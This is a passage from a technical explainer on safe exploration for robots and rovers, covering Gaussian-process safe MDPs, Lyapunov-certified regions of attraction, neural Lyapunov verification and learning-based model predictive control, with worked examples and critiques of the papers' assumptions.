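- Without the return test, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety test, it treated every cell as reachable and returnable, because the transition rule describes Mars as flat. It crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.
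- A rover choosing actions at random also attempted an unsafe move after a while.

Removing either test ended the exploration early, so the rover needed both on this terrain. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often SafeMDP would fail on unfamiliar ground. It used one area, and the team had to tune the GP's parameters to get a rover that was both safe and able to explore, which nobody could do before landing. The team also set $\beta = 2$, which gives a multiplier of only 1.41 by the paper's formula. If the GP is right, a move that barely passes has a 7.9% chance of being steeper than 25°. The team chose this value to demonstrate safety with less caution than the theorem requires, and aimed for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

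The reviewers also missed a comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which had inspired the Mars setup.

### What SafeMDP takes for granted

The assumption of deterministic transitions matters most for the return route. If a wheel slips on 1% of moves and puts the rover in the wrong cell, a return route of 100 moves goes as planned only 37% of the time. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause acknowledge that real MDPs are generally not deterministic and reply that the safety feature captures the uncertainty about the environment. This works for a slope that might be too steep, since a failed climb counts as unsafe, but it doesn't help with a sideways slip, which the algorithm doesn't model.

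If there are finitely many states, the learner can list them and check whether it can return from each one. The Mars map has 8,400 cells, which is manageable, but a robot arm with six state variables, each divided into only 20 values, has 64 million states. Robots with continuous and partly unknown dynamics need a different way to prove that they can return, such as one based on a Lyapunov function.

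The safety feature must also give some warning before it reaches the threshold. Height works because the ground usually steepens over several metres, and the rover can measure the change on the way. With a rock, the reading stays fine right up to the collision. One reviewer pointed out that the Lipschitz constant is infinite for obstacles and similar hazards. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, a later extension of SafeMDP, explicitly excludes yes-or-no hazards such as rocks and cliffs. A rover would need a camera or another sensor to detect them from a distance.

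Finally, SafeMDP never removes a state from its certified set. This is only right if the environment stays the same.

### Safety that changes with time

A solar-powered rover near the Moon's poles is safe only where there is light, so the safe areas change as the shadows move. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) treats safety as a function $g(t,s)$ of time and state. Its algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, uses a kernel over both, so a recent reading is more informative about a place's current safety than an old one. The algorithm also assumes a second Lipschitz constant, $L_t$, which bounds how fast safety can change over time.

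Under this assumption, a certificate expires. Suppose the lower bound at a cell is 0.5 above the threshold and $L_t$ is 0.1 per time step. The cell is then certified for five more steps. If $L_s$, the constant for distance, is 0.1 per cell, the neighbouring cells are certified for only four.

The return test has to change too. SafeMDP checks for a way back to $\hat{S}_{t-1}$, the states it certified earlier, but those states may be dark by the time the rover reaches them. The rover needs a way into $\hat{S}_{t+1}$, the states that will be safe at the next step, but that set depends on $\hat{S}_t$, which the algorithm is still computing. ST-SafeMDP avoids this circularity by using a conservative substitute for $\hat{S}_{t+1}$, made up of the states that the bounds from time $t-1$ already guarantee to be safe at time $t+1$, after subtracting $L_t$ for both steps.

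ST-SafeMDP plans one move at a time and takes a measurement in every cell it visits. Among the neighbouring expanders, it picks the one with the highest sum of predicted safety and weighted uncertainty. The sum includes predicted safety because a cell with a high value is likely to stay safe for longer.

Under the safety theorem, if the algorithm finds a certified state to enter, that state is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Wachi and colleagues give no counterpart to SafeMDP's completeness theorem. The check covers only one step past the next move, so the rover may still run out of certified moves, and they claim only to make this less likely.

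In 100 randomly generated 20 × 20 worlds, ST-SafeMDP had no failures, while a version that ignored time had 36. A version whose kernel lacked the term linking space and time had 25, so adding time to the model did not by itself prevent failures. Because it was cautious, ST-SafeMDP identified only 43% of the safe states, but the other two versions identified even fewer.

The second test used a square kilometre near the lunar south pole over about 15 days, with brightness as the safety feature. ST-SafeMDP identified 24% of the safe states and took no unsafe actions, while the version that ignored time took 17. The simulation suited the method well because it interpolated linearly between five images to get 200 time steps, so every shadow faded in gradually. The edge of a real shadow can cross a cell much faster, which would make a small $L_t$ wrong.

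### Collecting rewards as well

SafeMDP explores without trying to maximize a reward, such as the scientific results a Mars rover is sent to collect. Wachi, Sui and colleagues add an unknown reward, modeled with its own GP, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, also from 2018. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain. It then makes two plans, one assuming that all uncertain states are safe and the other that they are all unsafe. If the plans' expected rewards differ greatly, it is worth finding out which assumption is right. The algorithm considers only moves into states certified as safe, and chooses among them using a weighted average of the two expected rewards.

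In 100 simulated grid worlds, it earned 77% of the reward available to a learner that knew everything in advance, after exploring 7.4% of the grid. SafeMDP earned 70% and explored 10.6%. Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which the original SafeMDP experiments did not include, earned 74%. Results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the three-point lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is weak evidence that it performs better.

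SafeExpOpt-MDP doesn't guarantee a near-optimal reward. It can stay in a mediocre region when it hasn't expanded the certified safe set far enough. Wachi and Sui therefore adapt StageOpt's two stages to MDPs. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does. It then plans for the highest reward inside that set, using the upper confidence bound on each state's reward so that it also visits promising states it hasn't measured.

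Under their theorem, SNO-MDP is nearly optimal in all but $t^*$ time steps. The allowed shortfall is at least the safety failure probability times the highest possible total reward, so at least 5% of that total if the failure probability is 5%. The printed formula takes the square root of the multiplier in Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, which usually makes the intervals narrower than that theorem supports. With a squared norm of 10 and the other values from the earlier table of multipliers, the printed formula gives a multiplier of 3.2 instead of 3.6. The safety argument still works with the full multiplier.

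Expanding the whole safe set first can take most of the mission. Wachi and Sui add a stopping rule, ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety), that tests whether more expansion could increase the reward. It plans the best route over all states that might still be safe, using the upper bound on the reward outside the certified set and the lower bound inside it. If the route stays inside the certified set even though these bounds favor leaving, then leaving can't be worthwhile and the expansion ends. A practical version, P-ES², also weights each state by the probability that it is safe. It stops sooner but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward. Neither rule affects safety, because the rover still enters only certified states.

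Wachi and Sui compared the methods on a 40 × 30 grid of real Mars terrain with an invented reward. The table shows each method's total reward over the episode as a share of what a rover with full knowledge would receive.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less reward than SafeExpOpt-MDP, although only SNO-MDP has a near-optimality guarantee. That guarantee does not cover the first $t^*$ steps, and a rover with a limited mission may spend most of its time in them. Early stopping increased SNO-MDP's reward because the method stopped expanding the safe set once further expansion no longer mattered for the reward. GoOSE similarly saves trials by expanding the safe set only on request.

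## Regions of attraction certified with Lyapunov functions

A balancing robot's angle and speed vary continuously, so a learner can't search a finite set of states for a way back, and finding a path back from one state doesn't prove that one exists from neighboring states. With a Lyapunov function, the learner only has to check that this energy-like quantity falls over one step from each state, instead of tracing the whole path back.

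### Why a steady decrease proves stability

The policy $\pi$ is the controller that chooses the actions, and $f_\pi(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ under $\pi$. The target is the origin, an equilibrium where the system stays put, so $f_\pi(0) = 0$. The origin is asymptotically stable if the system stays close to it after any small enough push and eventually settles there again. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system settles at the origin under $\pi$.

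A candidate Lyapunov function $v$ is continuous, zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Its level sets

$$\mathcal{V}(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\}$$

are nested regions around the origin, like a bowl filled to different heights. Suppose that $f_\pi$ is continuous, that $\mathcal{V}(c)$ is closed and bounded, and that

$$v(f_\pi(x)) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ in } \mathcal{V}(c).$$

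Then all of $\mathcal{V}(c)$ belongs to the region of attraction.

The proof first shows that the system never leaves $\mathcal{V}(c)$, because each step from a state in this set lowers $v$ and so ends in the set too. The values of $v$ keep falling but can't go below zero, so they approach some limit $v^*$. If $v^*$ were positive, every state visited would lie where $v^* \le v(x) \le c$, a closed and bounded set without the origin. On that set the decrease $v(x) - v(f_\pi(x))$ is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value $m > 0$. Then $v$ would fall by at least $m$ at every step and drop below $v^*$ after finitely many steps, a contradiction. Hence $v^* = 0$, and the state converges to the origin, the only place where $v$ is zero.

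The Lyapunov function's decrease has to hold throughout the level set. If it fails on even a small patch, the system may enter that patch and leave the level set from there.

### An example with model error

Consider a system with one state variable and the rule

$$f_\pi(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x^3.$$

Near the origin, the cubic term is negligible and the state roughly halves at each step. The state stays fixed at $x = 1$ and diverges beyond it. With $v(x) = x^2$, $v$ decreases exactly when $0.5 + 0.5x^2 < 1$, so the Lyapunov test certifies every level set inside $|x| < 1$, which is the true region of attraction.

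Now suppose that this rule is only a model, and the real next state may differ from its prediction by up to $e$. The decrease is certain only if

$$0.5|x| + 0.5|x|^3 + e < |x|, \quad \text{or} \quad |x| - |x|^3 > 2e.$$

This holds for $|x|$ between about 0.21 and 0.88 when $e = 0.1$, and between about 0.04 and 0.98 when $e = 0.02$. It holds nowhere when $e = 0.2$, because $|x| - |x|^3$ never exceeds 0.385. Measurements that shrink the model error therefore extend the certified band at both ends.

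There is always a gap at the origin, even though the system is safest there. A state at 0.01 has almost no energy left to lose, and an error of 0.1 could easily push it farther out. The theorem doesn't apply as stated, but a weaker conclusion still holds. With $e = 0.1$, any state within 0.21 of the origin is followed by another within 0.21, so a system that starts within 0.88 ends up in this interval and stays there, which may be good enough for a drone holding its position.

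To prove that the system settles exactly at the target, the engineer must know more about the error near the target. If the error were at most $0.1|x|$, for example, the condition would become $0.6 + 0.5x^2 < 1$, which holds for all $|x|$ below 0.89. Without such a bound, the engineer needs a separate argument that the controller works close to the target, and this argument usually comes from the seed.

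### Learning the region of a fixed controller

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, use a GP to learn the model error from experiments. The controller and the Lyapunov function stay fixed. The system runs in continuous time and has the form

$$\dot{x} = f_\pi(x) + g_\pi(x),$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f_\pi$ is a known approximate model and $g_\pi$ is the unknown error, with a bounded RKHS norm. The Lyapunov condition becomes $\dot{v}(x) < 0$, where, for one state variable,

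$$\dot{v}(x) = v'(x)\,\big(f_\pi(x) + g_\pi(x)\big).$$

The calculation is easy in continuous time because $\dot{v}$ is the unknown $g_\pi$ multiplied by a known slope, $v'(x)$, plus a known number. A GP for $g_\pi$ therefore gives a GP for $\dot{v}$, whose standard deviation is $|v'(x)|$ times that of $g_\pi$. The disadvantage is that the learner has to measure $\dot{x}$ as well as $x$, or approximate it from successive states.

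Nobody can check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid. If $\dot{v}$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and every state lies within $\tau/2$ of a grid point, then it is enough that

$$\text{upper confidence bound on } \dot{v}(x) < -L\tau$$

at every grid point in the level set. The algorithm finds the largest level set that passes, moves to the state in it where the GP is most uncertain, takes a measurement and repeats. Near the origin $\dot{v}$ approaches zero, so the test can't succeed there. A seed level set, in which the engineer already knows that $v$ decreases, covers this gap.

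The experiment simulated an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright by a motor at its base. The motor was too weak to bring the rod back from a tilt of more than 30°. The engineer's model left out friction and used a mass of 0.10 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. The seed allowed tilts up to 5° and speeds up to 10° per second. The team modeled the error with a GP whose kernel was the product of a linear and a Matérn kernel. This product is zero at the origin, so the GP fixes the error at zero there, like the error of $0.1|x|$ in the example.

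The region computed from the engineer's model alone was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum falls. This is expected, because a motor can catch a lighter rod from a larger angle. After 100 measurements, the region certified with the GP lay inside the true region and was noticeably smaller. Part of the shortfall came from the margin $L\tau$, which a finer grid would reduce without further experiments.

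### Improving the policy along with the region

A region of attraction depends on the policy, so a better policy can make it larger. The 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues learns the model error, improves the policy and enlarges the certified region together. It works in discrete time, where the next state is $f(x,a)$ for state $x$ and action $a$.

The learner needs a confidence interval for $v(f(x,a))$, the value of $v$ after one step. Here the unknown dynamics pass through $v$, which is generally nonlinear, so the result is no longer Gaussian. The method gets around this with a Lipschitz constant $L_v$ for $v$. If the GP predicts the next state to within $\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}(x,a)$, then $v(f(x,a))$ lies in

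$$v(\mu_{n-1}(x,a)) \pm L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,a).$$

Here $\beta_n$ is the confidence multiplier itself, and $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the sum of the standard deviations of all the state variables. The upper end of the interval is $\bar{v}_n(x,a)$ and the lower end is $\underline{v}_n(x,a)$.

The policy passes the grid test on a level set if, at every grid point $x$ in it,

$$\bar{v}_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

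In this version $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The formula for $L_{\Delta v}$ comes from bounding what changes when the state moves a distance $\tau$ from a grid point. The value $v(x)$ changes by at most $L_v\tau$. The policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so state and action together change by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$. The next state then changes by at most $L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$, and its value by at most $L_v L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$.

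In the one-dimensional example, $v = x^2$ has slope at most 2 on $|x| \le 1$. If the next state changes at most twice as fast as the state, then $L_{\Delta v} = 2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$. The table uses the exact worst-case value of $v$ after the step.

| Model error | $\tau$ | Decrease certified for $\lvert x\rvert$ between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No grid, every state checked | 0.04 and 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.11 and 0.98 |
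| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 and 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | Nowhere |

A coarse grid mostly widens the gap at the origin. The test always fails at the grid point nearest the origin, however good the model is. That point lies within $\tau$ of the origin, so $v$ is at most $L_v\tau$ there. To pass, $v$ would have to decrease by more than the margin $L_{\Delta v}\tau$, which is at least as large as $L_v\tau$, so it would have to become negative, which it can't.

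The method therefore depends on an initial policy that is known to stabilize the system in some small set of states. The algorithm simply records those states and the policy's actions in them as having passed the test. Close to the origin, the bounds recorded for them are below zero, which is impossible, and safety there comes from the assumption about the initial policy, not from data. A new policy can't pass the test on its own near the origin, so it should use the initial policy's actions there.

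### Trying actions the policy would not choose

A learner that always follows its policy learns nothing about other actions. But it doesn't have to find an action that lowers $v$ in order to try it safely. It is enough that the system stays in the certified level set $\mathcal{V}(c_n)$, because the policy can bring it back from anywhere in there. The safe state-action set is therefore

$$\mathcal{S}_n = \{(x,a) : x \in \mathcal{V}(c_n),\ \bar{v}_n(x,a) \le c_n\}.$$

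Suppose that in the example an action adds a push to the next state, and the model error stays at 0.02. The certified region reaches 0.98. At $x = 0.3$, the next state without a push is at most 0.18, so the learner may push outward by up to 0.8. At $x = 0.9$, the next state without a push can be as high as 0.83, so the largest allowed push is 0.14. The learner can therefore try larger pushes near the target than near the edge of the region.

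Among the pairs in $\mathcal{S}_n$, the learner tries the one with the widest interval:

$$(x_n,a_n) = \arg\max_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{S}_n}\; \bar{v}_n(x,a) - \underline{v}_n(x,a).$$

This rule resembles SafeOpt's, but it considers every safe pair, not only expanders and possible maximizers. In between, any exploration scheme may move the system around the level set, provided that the current policy takes over as a backup whenever the next action might take the system outside it.

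### What Theorem 4 guarantees

The paper's main result, Theorem 4, concerns an idealized algorithm. In each round this algorithm finds the policy with the largest certifiable level set, among all policies with Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$. It chooses from finitely many exploratory actions, intersects successive confidence intervals as SafeOpt does, and uses Lipschitz constants to extend safety from known pairs to new ones. The model error must have a bounded RKHS norm and the noise must be sub-Gaussian. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of the following then hold:

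- In every round, the certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- In every round, each pair in $\mathcal{S}_n$ leads to a state in that region.
- After finitely many measurements, $\mathcal{S}_n$ contains every pair that a learner with the same Lipschitz constants could have certified by learning $v(f(x,a))$ to within $\varepsilon$, and no pair that would remain uncertifiable even with perfect measurements.

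The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's and is at least as pessimistic, since the set it counts now contains state-action pairs. The printed formula also divides by $L_v^2$ where it should multiply, because a steeper $v$ turns the same error in the next state into a larger error in its value and so requires more measurements.

Two conditions are hard to meet in practice. Searching over all policies with a given Lipschitz constant is intractable, as the paper acknowledges. The sampling rule also requires the learner to be able to bring the system to any state in the level set, but a pendulum can't reach every combination of angle and speed from its current state. Parts of the level set may therefore stay unexplored, and the third guarantee fails. The first two guarantees still hold because they don't depend on where the learner measures.

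### The practical algorithm and the pendulum

The practical version lacks the exploration guarantee. It adjusts the policy by gradient descent to lower a long-run cost, with a penalty that grows with the worst-case value of $v$ after each step. The penalty only discourages violations, so the algorithm then computes the largest level set that passes the grid test for the new policy. If that set has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy. It also limits exploratory actions to those near the policy's own, since data about very different actions rarely help to enlarge the region.

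Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum. The approximate model was linear, ignored friction and again assumed too low a mass, so the policy designed for it pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy controlled it much better than the initial one.

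In the experiment, the team fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of using the theorem's intervals. They describe this as a high-probability condition for each state separately, not for all states jointly.

They also replaced the global Lipschitz constant of $v$ with local ones, which they say keeps the guarantee and greatly speeds up exploration. In the one-dimensional example, the global constant of 2 and an error of 0.02 put the upper bound on $v$ after a step 0.04 above the prediction everywhere. Even without a grid, this raises the inner edge of the certified band from 0.04 to 0.24. A local constant removes most of this increase because $x^2$ is almost flat near the origin.

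The pendulum experiment shows that the procedure can work with a neural network policy and few measurements, but it is limited evidence for safety. It used a single simulated system with two state variables, and the chosen kernel could represent the errors in the system's model. The paper reports no failure rate across many different systems, which would be needed to test a stated probability.

### Where the Lyapunov function comes from

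Both methods take $v$ as given. Energy is a natural candidate for a mechanical system, because friction reduces it. This works for a pendulum that hangs down. When the target is the upright position, the engineer needs a different function, because the potential energy is at its maximum there and so the total energy isn't at its lowest.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a value function, the total future cost under a policy. If each step costs $r(x) > 0$ away from the origin, the total cost satisfies

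$$v(x) = r(x) + v(f_\pi(x)),$$

so $v$ falls by exactly $r(x)$ at each step (the paper prints the resulting inequality the wrong way round). Reinforcement learning computes such functions anyway.

The practical algorithm discounts future costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which changes the equation to $v(x) = r(x) + \gamma v(f_\pi(x))$. Then $v$ decreases only where $r(x) > (1-\gamma)v(x)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the immediate cost $r(x)$ has to exceed 1% of the total discounted cost $v(x)$. The algorithm also computes $v$ from the GP's mean prediction, and the real system may behave differently. The value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function, and the grid test still has to show that it decreases.

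A bad candidate doesn't endanger the system, but it can make the certified region much too small, as a system with two state variables shows:

$$x' = 0.5x + 2y, \qquad y' = 0.5y.$$

The system settles at the origin from every starting state, because $y$ halves at each step and $x$ follows. With $v = x^2 + y^2$, the step from $(0,1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$ raises $v$ from 1 to 4.25. $v$ also rises from proportionally smaller states, so this function certifies no level set. With $v = x^2 + 8y^2$, the same step lowers $v$ from 8 to 6, and a short calculation shows that $v$ falls from every other state except the origin, so this function certifies the whole plane. The certified region therefore depends on the choice of function, even when the system is known perfectly.

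*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) calls the general problem a shape mismatch. The level sets of a quadratic function are ellipses. If the true region is long and bent, the largest ellipse that fits inside it leaves most of it uncertified, and more data about the dynamics won't change that. Theorem 4 has the same limitation, since it guarantees the best region only for the given $v$.

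Using polynomials for $v$ allows level sets with more shapes. The sum-of-squares method writes $v$ as a sum of squared polynomials and uses convex optimization to find a $v$ with a large valid level set. The method requires polynomial dynamics, which a motor with a torque limit doesn't have.

### Learning the Lyapunov function

Richards and colleagues replace the polynomial with a neural network $\phi$ and set $v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x)$. They build each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. This makes $v$ zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for any network weights, so they only need to check that $v$ decreases along trajectories.

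Training fits a level set of $v$ to the region of attraction, as a classifier fits a boundary between two groups. It starts from the largest level set that passes the grid test:

1. Take states in a somewhat larger level set and simulate the system forward from them.
2. Label a state as safe if its trajectory enters the certified set, since the system will settle from there.
3. Adjust the network so that the safe states fall inside the level set and $v$ decreases on them.
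4. Run the grid test again to find the new certified set.

The certified set can shrink from one round to the next, and it may never fill the true region of attraction. Failures tend to start near the origin, where $v$ is flat and small changes in the network can stop $v$ from decreasing along trajectories. Richards and colleagues therefore gave states with small $v$ more weight in training.

On a simulated pendulum with a torque limit, the network's level set eventually covered most of the true region of attraction, far more than a quadratic function or a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial did. The sum-of-squares method couldn't represent the torque limit, so the polynomial was computed for a pendulum without one. Its poor result therefore reflects that restriction more than the flexibility of polynomials.

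Step 1 is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine it means starting from an uncertified state, which safe exploration has to avoid. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with the GP's mean prediction instead. If that prediction is wrong, training produces a badly shaped $v$, but the machine is still protected if the region is certified with the GP's confidence bounds.

### Proving the decrease without a grid

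*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) distinguishes three increasingly ambitious tasks: verifying a given Lyapunov function and controller, finding a valid pair, and finding a pair with the largest possible region of attraction. Every approach requires verification, and verifying a neural network on a grid with a global Lipschitz constant is usually inefficient.

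One alternative is an SMT solver, a program that either proves no state violates a set of formulas or reports a possible violation. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses such a solver to check a function made of a quadratic term, which gives it a sensible basic form, plus a neural network that adjusts that form.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that solvers of this kind scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. Their tutorial applies α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of inputs. If the lower bound on the decrease in the Lyapunov function is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again on the parts.

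The one-dimensional example shows why splitting works, even with very crude bounds. For $x$ between 0.2 and 0.9, $v(x)$ is at least 0.04 and the value after one step is at most 0.66, so these bounds don't prove that $v$ decreases. For $x$ between 0.5 and 0.55, $v(x)$ is at least 0.25 and the next value is at most 0.13, so $v$ decreases throughout that box. The program uses tighter, linear bounds and can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. Unlike a uniform grid, it uses small boxes only where the decrease is slight.

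Because the program works on boxes and the theorem needs a level set, Li and colleagues restate the condition. For every $x$ in a box $\mathcal{B}$ around the target, at least one of these has to hold:

- $v(f_\pi(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,v(x)$, for some fixed $\kappa > 0$, and the next state is still in $\mathcal{B}$
- $v(x) \ge \rho$, so that $x$ lies outside the level set in question

Without the second option, $v$ would have to decrease in the corners of the box as well, and many valid functions would fail.

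The gap at the origin remains. For continuous-time systems, the tutorial excludes a small inner level set and proves that the system enters it in finite time and stays there. This is the same weaker conclusion as in the example with model error, and Li and colleagues consider it sufficient in practice when the inner set is small.

The strongest reported results come from learning the controller and the Lyapunov function together. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem of Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. The state's distance from the target, added up along its whole future trajectory, is finite if the system settles quickly enough and infinite if it never settles. Squeezing this total into the range from 0 to 1 gives a function that stays below 1 inside the region and reaches 1 at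 its edge.

The first stage of training fits a network to this function, using states from both inside and outside the current estimate. Random sampling would rarely find states inside it. For a pole balanced on a cart, for example, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. The second stage searches for states where the decrease condition fails and retrains the network on them, and α,β-CROWN then checks the result. Li and colleagues report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with the SMT solver dReal.

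In a six-dimensional state space, a region with 150,000 times the volume is only about 7 times wider in each direction. The methods also learn different controllers, so part of the gain may come from a controller that recovers from more states rather than from a better certificate for the same controller.

All these proofs apply to the dynamics that the engineer gives the verifier. An exact proof for a pendulum with the wrong mass would have certified the same unsafe states as the approximate model did in the 2016 experiment. The tutorial does allow for bounded disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to $v$ in a step that otherwise lowers $v$ by at least the fraction $\kappa$, the system stays in the level set at height $\rho$ as long as $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers systems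 with random dynamics.

A GP could provide the missing connection to the real machine, since its confidence interval bounds how far the real next state can be from the prediction. The verifier would then replace the grid test, but justifying the error bound would still require the GP and its assumptions.

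## Safe plans over many steps with learned dynamics

A Lyapunov certificate confines the learner to one level set, even if the system could safely leave and return. For example, a car certified only near the centre of its lane may be able to swing wide and come back. Planning methods allow such excursions. Before acting, the learner computes a short sequence of actions and bounds the states that the system might reach along the way. It accepts the sequence only if all those states satisfy the constraints and the final states lie in a terminal set, where a backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. A certified Lyapunov level set can serve as the terminal set.

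The learner usually carries out only the first action or first few actions of its plan, then measures the new state and plans again, a method called model predictive control (MPC). This is difficult with a learned model because the model's errors accumulate over the plan.

### How errors compound

Suppose the model predicts the next state to within $e$, and the system has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart one step later. After one step the prediction can be off by $e$. The next step can stretch that error to $Le$ and add another $e$. After $T$ steps the worst-case error is

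$$e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = e\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The table uses $e = 0.05$.

| Steps | Worst case, $L = 1.2$ | Errors treated as independent, $L = 1.2$ | Worst case, feedback lowers $L$ to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 9.33 | 2.89 | 0.25 |

If the state is a position in metres, a robot in the middle of a corridor two metres wide can't certify a ten-step plan with $L = 1.2$. Halving $e$ with a better model halves the error at every step, but the plan can then be only about four steps longer before the error is as large as before.

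Feedback helps far more, because a plan that fixes all its actions in advance can't use what the learner observes along the way. If the plan instead includes a rule for correcting deviations, and the rule lowers $L$ to 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.25, however long the plan is. The corrections use some of the available motor power, so the planner has to reserve power for them.

The middle column treats 0.05 as two standard deviations and adds up the errors as if they were independent, so that they partly cancel. Independence is a reasonable assumption for gusts of wind, but model error is a fixed function of state and action. If the model underestimates the pull of a motor in one state, it probably does so in the next state too, and both errors push the state in the same direction. A constant error of 0.05 grows to 1.30 after ten steps, nearly three times the value in the middle column.

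### Planning a way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, avoid the independence assumption. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, writes the dynamics as

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the action, $h$ is a known approximate model and $g$ is its unknown error. A GP models $g$, which must have a bounded RKHS norm. The constraints on states and actions are known.

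SafeMPC bounds the possible states at each step with an ellipsoid. Suppose that the current state lies somewhere in an ellipsoid with centre $p$, and that no point of it is farther than $r$ from $p$. The algorithm replaces $h$ with a linear approximation around $p$, which turns the ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. It also replaces $g$ with the GP's mean at $p$. For a fixed action, the error of these replacements in each state variable is at most

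$$\beta\,\sigma(p,u) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, r^2 + L_g\, r.$$

The first term is the GP's confidence interval at the centre, with multiplier $\beta$. The second covers the curvature of $h$, where $L_{\nabla h}$ is the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. The third covers the change in $g$ between the centre and the edge. SafeMPC encloses this box of errors in an ellipsoid, adds that ellipsoid to the first one, and encloses the sum in a new ellipsoid. The next step starts from this new ellipsoid.

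Every approximation contains the set it replaces, so if the GP's intervals hold everywhere, the real system stays inside the whole sequence of ellipsoids, with no further failure probability for each step. The drawback is that the approximations enlarge the sets. An ellipsoid around a box with $n$ equal sides must be $\sqrt{n}$ times as wide as the box, which is 1.4 times for two state variables and 2.4 times for six.

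SafeMPC then searches for a sequence of feedback rules that keeps every ellipsoid within the constraints and puts the last one inside the terminal set. This search can fail. A solver may not find a plan, or no new plan may exist from the state that the system has reached. Safety doesn't depend on success, because the previous plan is still available. Take a plan of four steps:

1. The learner starts in the terminal set, where the backup policy is safe.
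2. It finds a four-step plan that ends in the terminal set and carries out the first step.
3. It looks for a new four-step plan from the state it has reached. If it finds one, it switches to it.
4. If it finds none, it follows the remaining three steps of the old plan. These still lead to the terminal set, where the backup policy takes over.

By induction, the learner has a safe way back at every moment. Koller and colleagues prove that the system satisfies all constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof depends on a terminal set that is valid for the real system, which they acknowledge is difficult to find in general.

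SafeMPC can compute a second, longer plan for performance, separate from its plan for returning to safety. A car, for example, can return to the centre of its lane within a few steps, but needs longer to prepare for a bend. The two plans only have to share their first action. The longer plan can use a crude approximation of uncertainty, because mistakes in it worsen performance but don't affect the return plan.

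Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables and the same kind of flawed model that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in their 2017 experiment. They measured how much information the learner gathered about $g$. With a one-step plan, the learner could go only one step outside the terminal set and soon learned little more. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the ellipsoid at the end of the plan was initially so large that few excursions passed the test. Adding the performance plan increased the information gathered at every plan length above one.

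The paper doesn't report the number of violations. The team also fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of using the theorem's value, and derived the terminal set from the pendulum's true region of attraction, which would be unknown in practice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice of plan length than about safety. An extended version appeared as *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

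### Making sure the learner explores

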